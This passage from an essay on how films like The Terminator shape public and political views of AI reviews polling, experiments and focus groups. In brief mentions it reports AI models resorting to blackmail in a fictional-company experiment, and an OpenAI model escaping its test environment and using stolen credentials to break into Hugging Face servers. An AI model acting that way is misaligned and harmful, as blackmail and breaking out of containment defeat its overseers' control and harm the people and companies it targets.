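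Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum's speech in the question he tabled for a House of Lords debate in January 2026. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate explains loss of control using an international scientific report and recent experiments. In one experiment, AI models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail inside a fictional company.

### "Skynet Day" and the alarm in Congress

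In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kellman and Bahr (2026) call July 22 "Skynet Day" in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press story whose title refers to the director of *The Terminator*. They describe the name as new shorthand but do not say who coined it, and they add that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand." They also write that US officials sometimes use *Terminator* language to frame the ethics of military AI, but the only official they quote as an example is Selva, from ten years earlier.

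Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traces the alarm in Congress that September to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Coxon posted that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. The intrusion at Hugging Face seven weeks earlier may have made them more willing to believe the warnings, but Solender does not mention it.

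Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into every AI system. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down, but this resemblance does not show where Lieu's idea came from, because researchers have their own reasons to worry about systems that resist being switched off. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar planned a separate bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

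Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered AI risk urgent. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

### Is the comparison fair?

That loss of credibility is one reason many AI risk campaigners want people to stop bringing up the Terminator. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, recalling that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it." She objects that the film makes people picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul," when real systems have no malevolence. Campaigners do use some films, however. According to the BBC's *AI threats*, the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement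 that Sunak echoed, used Pixar's *WALL-E* to illustrate the danger of humanity becoming completely dependent on machines.

A pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022), argues that the campaigners have misremembered the film. It points out that Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, and fights back when they try to shut it down, but does not hate them. Researchers expect much the same of a capable system with the wrong goal. skluug also thinks the usual denial backfires, because an audience that hears "it's not like *Terminator*" and then a description of machines wiping out humanity will suspect that the speaker is hiding something.

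The post concedes that the time travel is absurd and that the war in the film is too evenly matched, because a truly superior intelligence would leave no resistance. In a later post, *followup on terminator*, the same author expressed limited confidence in the thesis and said commenters had raised valid objections.

The post is right about Skynet's motive, but the film is misleading about the trigger. Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, while the case for worrying about real systems doesn't depend on self-awareness. Yet reporters asked Altman about self-awareness in 2023. A policymaker who took that idea from the film would watch for signs of consciousness instead of checking whether a system follows instructions and accepts correction.

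The film may also draw attention away from the AI that armies already use. According to *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, defense officials use popular culture to explain what is at stake, and talk of Terminators may mask "mundane" applications such as data processing and decision support. Shanahan's answer to Peters is consistent with this, because almost any real system looks harmless compared with Skynet.

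Kellman and Bahr describe Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine the targets independently. If they do, Lavender passes Selva's test, because a human makes the final decision. But a film about machines acting alone does little to prompt questions about how accurate the rankings are or how carefully anyone checks them.

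The senators at the 2019 hearing spent most of their time on procurement, competition with China and research by small businesses, although Skynet was mentioned. Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired the hearing, finished by asking about "the more mundane, everyday uses of AI," including audits and aircraft maintenance.

Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, focuses more on why people keep making the comparison than on whether it is fair. He argues that people understand a new problem through examples that come easily to mind, and that history offers very few examples of a technology that might end the world. The best real parallel he had seen was research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Experts have the same difficulty. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later led the British government's AI taskforce, drew on *Jurassic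 Park* in an essay warning about "God-like AI."

This would explain how Selva could use the films to warn and Shanahan could use them to reassure. It also implies that officials will need the films less as real incidents accumulate. Nobody mentions the films in Solender's report on the alarm of September 2026.

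## Surveys and experiments on fiction and views of AI

Many critics of AI regulation argue that decades of hostile machines on screen have taught people to fear AI, and that this fear makes voters and politicians favor pauses, licensing and precaution. Their argument is broader than the claim that *Dead Reckoning* swayed President Biden, and it depends little on when he watched the film, because similar films had already been coming out for half a century.

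Adam Thierer, who wrote the book *Permissionless Innovation*, argues in *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) that the genre's "relentless dystopianism" makes it easier to pass laws that treat a new technology as "guilty until proven innocent." He expects such laws to slow progress and drive talented people out of the field. His examples begin with *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot," and include many later films and series with menacing machines. He also thinks that films distract regulators from practical problems such as the safety of drones and driverless cars. Other opponents of regulation add that a pause adopted in fear would be hard to lift, because people tend to stick with whatever rule is in force.

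Steven Greenhut made a shorter version of the case in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning had alarmed Congress. In R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), he writes that people "steeped in dystopian movies" easily start thinking about building a bunker. But his objections to regulation have little to do with films. He doubts that governments that struggle to modernize a motor vehicle department's computers can control systems that puzzle their makers, and he expects new rules to protect big companies from startups. He also finds AI unsettling. He felt manipulated when a chatbot flattered him until he asked it to stop, then turned harsh.

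Thierer relies mostly on lists of films, alarming headlines and quotations from experts who thought human-level AI was remote or impossible. That view looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2022. Thierer does not measure what viewers believe or trace any particular rule to a film.

The argument holds only if watching these films makes people more hostile to AI and that hostility leads them to support restrictions. Officials must also share these views, or give in to voters who hold them, and write different rules as a result. The effect on viewers is psychologically plausible. Some political scientists think that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences" that train them to think in slightly different ways, and Drezner cites research suggesting that people process fiction and nonfiction in broadly the same way. Several researchers have tested whether hostile machines on screen turn viewers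 against real ones.

### The "killer robots" tests

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Since it began in 2013, it has faced a version of Thierer's complaint, with critics accusing it of using a scary name to frighten people about a complex subject. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, checked whether the name had that effect and reported the results on the academic blog Duck of Minerva.

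Carpenter used the polling firm YouGov to ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots." A second question, on whether they supported a ban campaign, referred either to "fully autonomous weapons" or to "killer robots." The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either description, and nearly 40 percent were strongly opposed. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear that already existed.

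Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarized for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterward, so that only the first group had the films fresh in mind. They also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots." Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

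People were randomly assigned to each version, so these results are fairly good evidence that a label or a reminder of films does not frighten the public much. A small effect could still have gone unnoticed, because with about 500 people in each group, a gap of less than roughly six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even the neutral wording could have reminded people of the Terminator, since it asked about machines that decide whom to kill.

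The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and those among them who answered the film questions first were even more opposed. But the researchers could not randomly assign how much science fiction people had seen. Heavy viewers may differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology, and people who already dislike the idea of armed robots may enjoy films in which robots are the villains. Such differences are less likely to explain the effect of question order among these viewers, because the order was random. The effect suggests that a reminder of films can strengthen an opinion that fans already hold, although it comes from a small part of one sample.

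Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons for not wanting a machine to decide to kill. People don't always know where their opinions come from, so these answers can't rule out an influence from films, but they make it hard to claim that the opposition is based on little more than *The Terminator*.

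### Among the campaigners

The study closest to actual policymaking, Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (2016), is about activists. Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the movement against autonomous weapons and attended key campaign events as a participant-observer. She did this because scholars often asserted that popular culture and global policy were related but rarely checked by observing the people involved.

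Campaigners did use films. Carpenter cites two 2014 pieces by the campaigner Mary Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots." But in a comment under her Duck of Minerva post, Carpenter said her conversations with people in the movement suggested that they had chosen the label "killer robots" mainly to interest the media. She thought it had worked.

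This suggests that fiction could influence diplomats' agendas in a way that an opinion survey would miss. A film can help a campaign get press coverage, and that coverage can bring the subject to diplomats' attention, even if nobody's opinion of the weapons changes. Confirming this would require interviewing the diplomats too and asking what made them take up the issue.

### When viewers support the technology

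The best survey on whether hostile machines on screen turn people against AI did not find that those who watch the most science fiction like AI least. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn. The Charles Koch Foundation funded the work.

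The researchers first asked people what came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people, fewer than 2 percent, named the *Terminator* films or Skynet. "Robots" was a far more common answer. Another 13 percent described AI as dangerous or out of control, but regular viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to do so. Support for AI was lower among people who described it this way, but not among those who mentioned a fictional AI.

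Brewer and colleagues used the second round of interviews to measure changes in opinion over six months. Science-fiction viewing did not predict a change in support for AI on its own, but it did in combination with other habits. The averages below are on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

| Group | Rarely or never watch science fiction | Watch it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
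| Regularly follow technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talk about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed technology news were more supportive than other people, but fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues were much less supportive. Some later researchers cite the survey only as evidence that science-fiction viewing is associated with support for AI, leaving out the lower support among fans who often talked about technology. These combinations explained less than one percent of the variation in people's attitudes, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating them.

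They suggest that the news mattered because it was mostly favorable. In a sample of 114 news stories from the period, 55 percent presented AI as a source of progress and 33 percent as a danger, so fans who followed the news may have seen the menacing films as exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because frightening plots are more fun to discuss. If this explanation of the news's effect is right, the alarming coverage of 2026 could turn the same fans against AI.

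An earlier experiment by Bingaman and others, which Brewer and colleagues describe, fits this account. Participants were least supportive of AI when they saw a warning about its dangers with menacing pictures, some of Skynet, and most supportive when they read about its benefits and saw friendly robots. This shows more directly that fictional images can affect support for AI, though the experiment involved a single sitting and the images came with a message.

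Viewers can also warm to technologies that films make look frightening. In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (transforming another planet so that people could live there). Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of both, even though *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned as servants and tortured. For terraforming, the link depended on how absorbed people said they became in the stories. Qualtrics questioned everyone only once, so it is unclear whether the stories made people more supportive or people who already liked these technologies watched more science fiction. David Kirby has argued that even a frightening film can make people want a technology by showing it at work, citing the virtual reality in *The Lawnmower Man*.

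### Before and after real AI

Most of this research was done before ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system that resembled those in films. To see what had changed, Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 30 students in Budapest in 2021 and 2022 and another 30 in 2024 and 2025. None studied science or engineering. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and asked separately what the students expected to happen.

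Fifty of the sixty participants brought up science fiction without being specifically prompted. They drew on it especially to describe bad futures, and one student's entire description was "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, and often amounted to robots doing the housework. Some had picked up the plots secondhand, including one who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

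But most of the students did not expect such things to happen. Only two of the sixty considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. They usually thought it exaggerated a real problem, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film, whereas Thierer fears the opposite.

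Students in the later group relied less on films, apparently because they had used ChatGPT and similar tools. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. These were different people from the first group, and all were young, educated city-dwellers, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

American focus groups in the summer of 2026 gave a different impression of how real AI affects people's use of films. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found the message fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm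 replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risk began to seem plausible to them.

They also started to name films, among them *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*. This seems to contradict the idea that people need films less once they have real examples, though Engagious acknowledges that it may have prompted the references by adding the words "science fiction" and "Hollywood" to the August script. The account of the break-in made the risk believable, so the groups are better evidence that real events make people think of films than that films make people afraid of real events.

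Engagious does not say who paid for the tests. Its *Swing Voter Project* describes the firm's work as testing "business and issue-advocacy messaging" and presents the main result as a persuasive narrative for safety rules, which would be most useful to a group campaigning for them. The effect of the Hugging Face story is uncertain because Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and does not give the number of participants.

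### From worry to political pressure

Even people who fear extinction from AI may not demand much of their representatives. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports a randomized trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about various harms from AI and then rated how willing they were to act. Extinction, the harm most familiar from films, scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) attributes such results to people's tendency to avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

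The July focus groups suggest the same thing. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported all six policies Engagious presented, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch." People had more immediate reasons to want controls, such as concerns about jobs, privacy and harm to children.

Willingness to act is a demanding measure, however. Someone who would never join a protest might still tell a pollster that AI should require a license, and a politician might respond to the poll or to worried voters like those Senator Blumenthal described. Films could still influence Congress indirectly in this way, but these results suggest that fear of a machine uprising creates less political pressure than more ordinary complaints do.

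### Testing legislators

None of these researchers studied legislators, and apparently no one else has studied how fiction affects legislators' views of AI. Results from the public may not carry over, because members of Congress also hear from experts, lobbyists and party leaders, whose influence could easily outweigh a film's. But an average effect near zero among 1,000 citizens is compatible with a large effect on one person, who could be a president. In 1983, for example, Reagan asked General Vessey about *WarGames*, which no survey of Americans would have predicted.

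A workable experiment could start with American state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members and have passed their own AI laws. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to watch a film about losing control of AI, attend a factual briefing on the same risk, or watch an unrelated film. Including the briefing would let researchers tell whether the story itself had an effect or whether any mention of the subject would have done the same.

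The legislators would rank AI against other issues before the session and again two months later, which would reveal an agenda effect. The researchers could look for a content effect by asking them to amend a short model bill and checking whether those who had watched the film added provisions that matched its plot. The researchers could then follow the bills each member sponsored and the questions each asked at hearings over the next year.

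Such an experiment would measure the effect of one more film on people who have nearly all seen several. It could not measure the decades of exposure that Thierer has in mind, because there is no comparable group of legislators who grew up without hostile machines on screen. Researchers could instead ask legislators which films they had seen and check whether this predicted their votes on AI bills, controlling for party, age and district. But legislators choose their own films, so the researchers would face the same problem that Young and Carpenter had with their heavy viewers.
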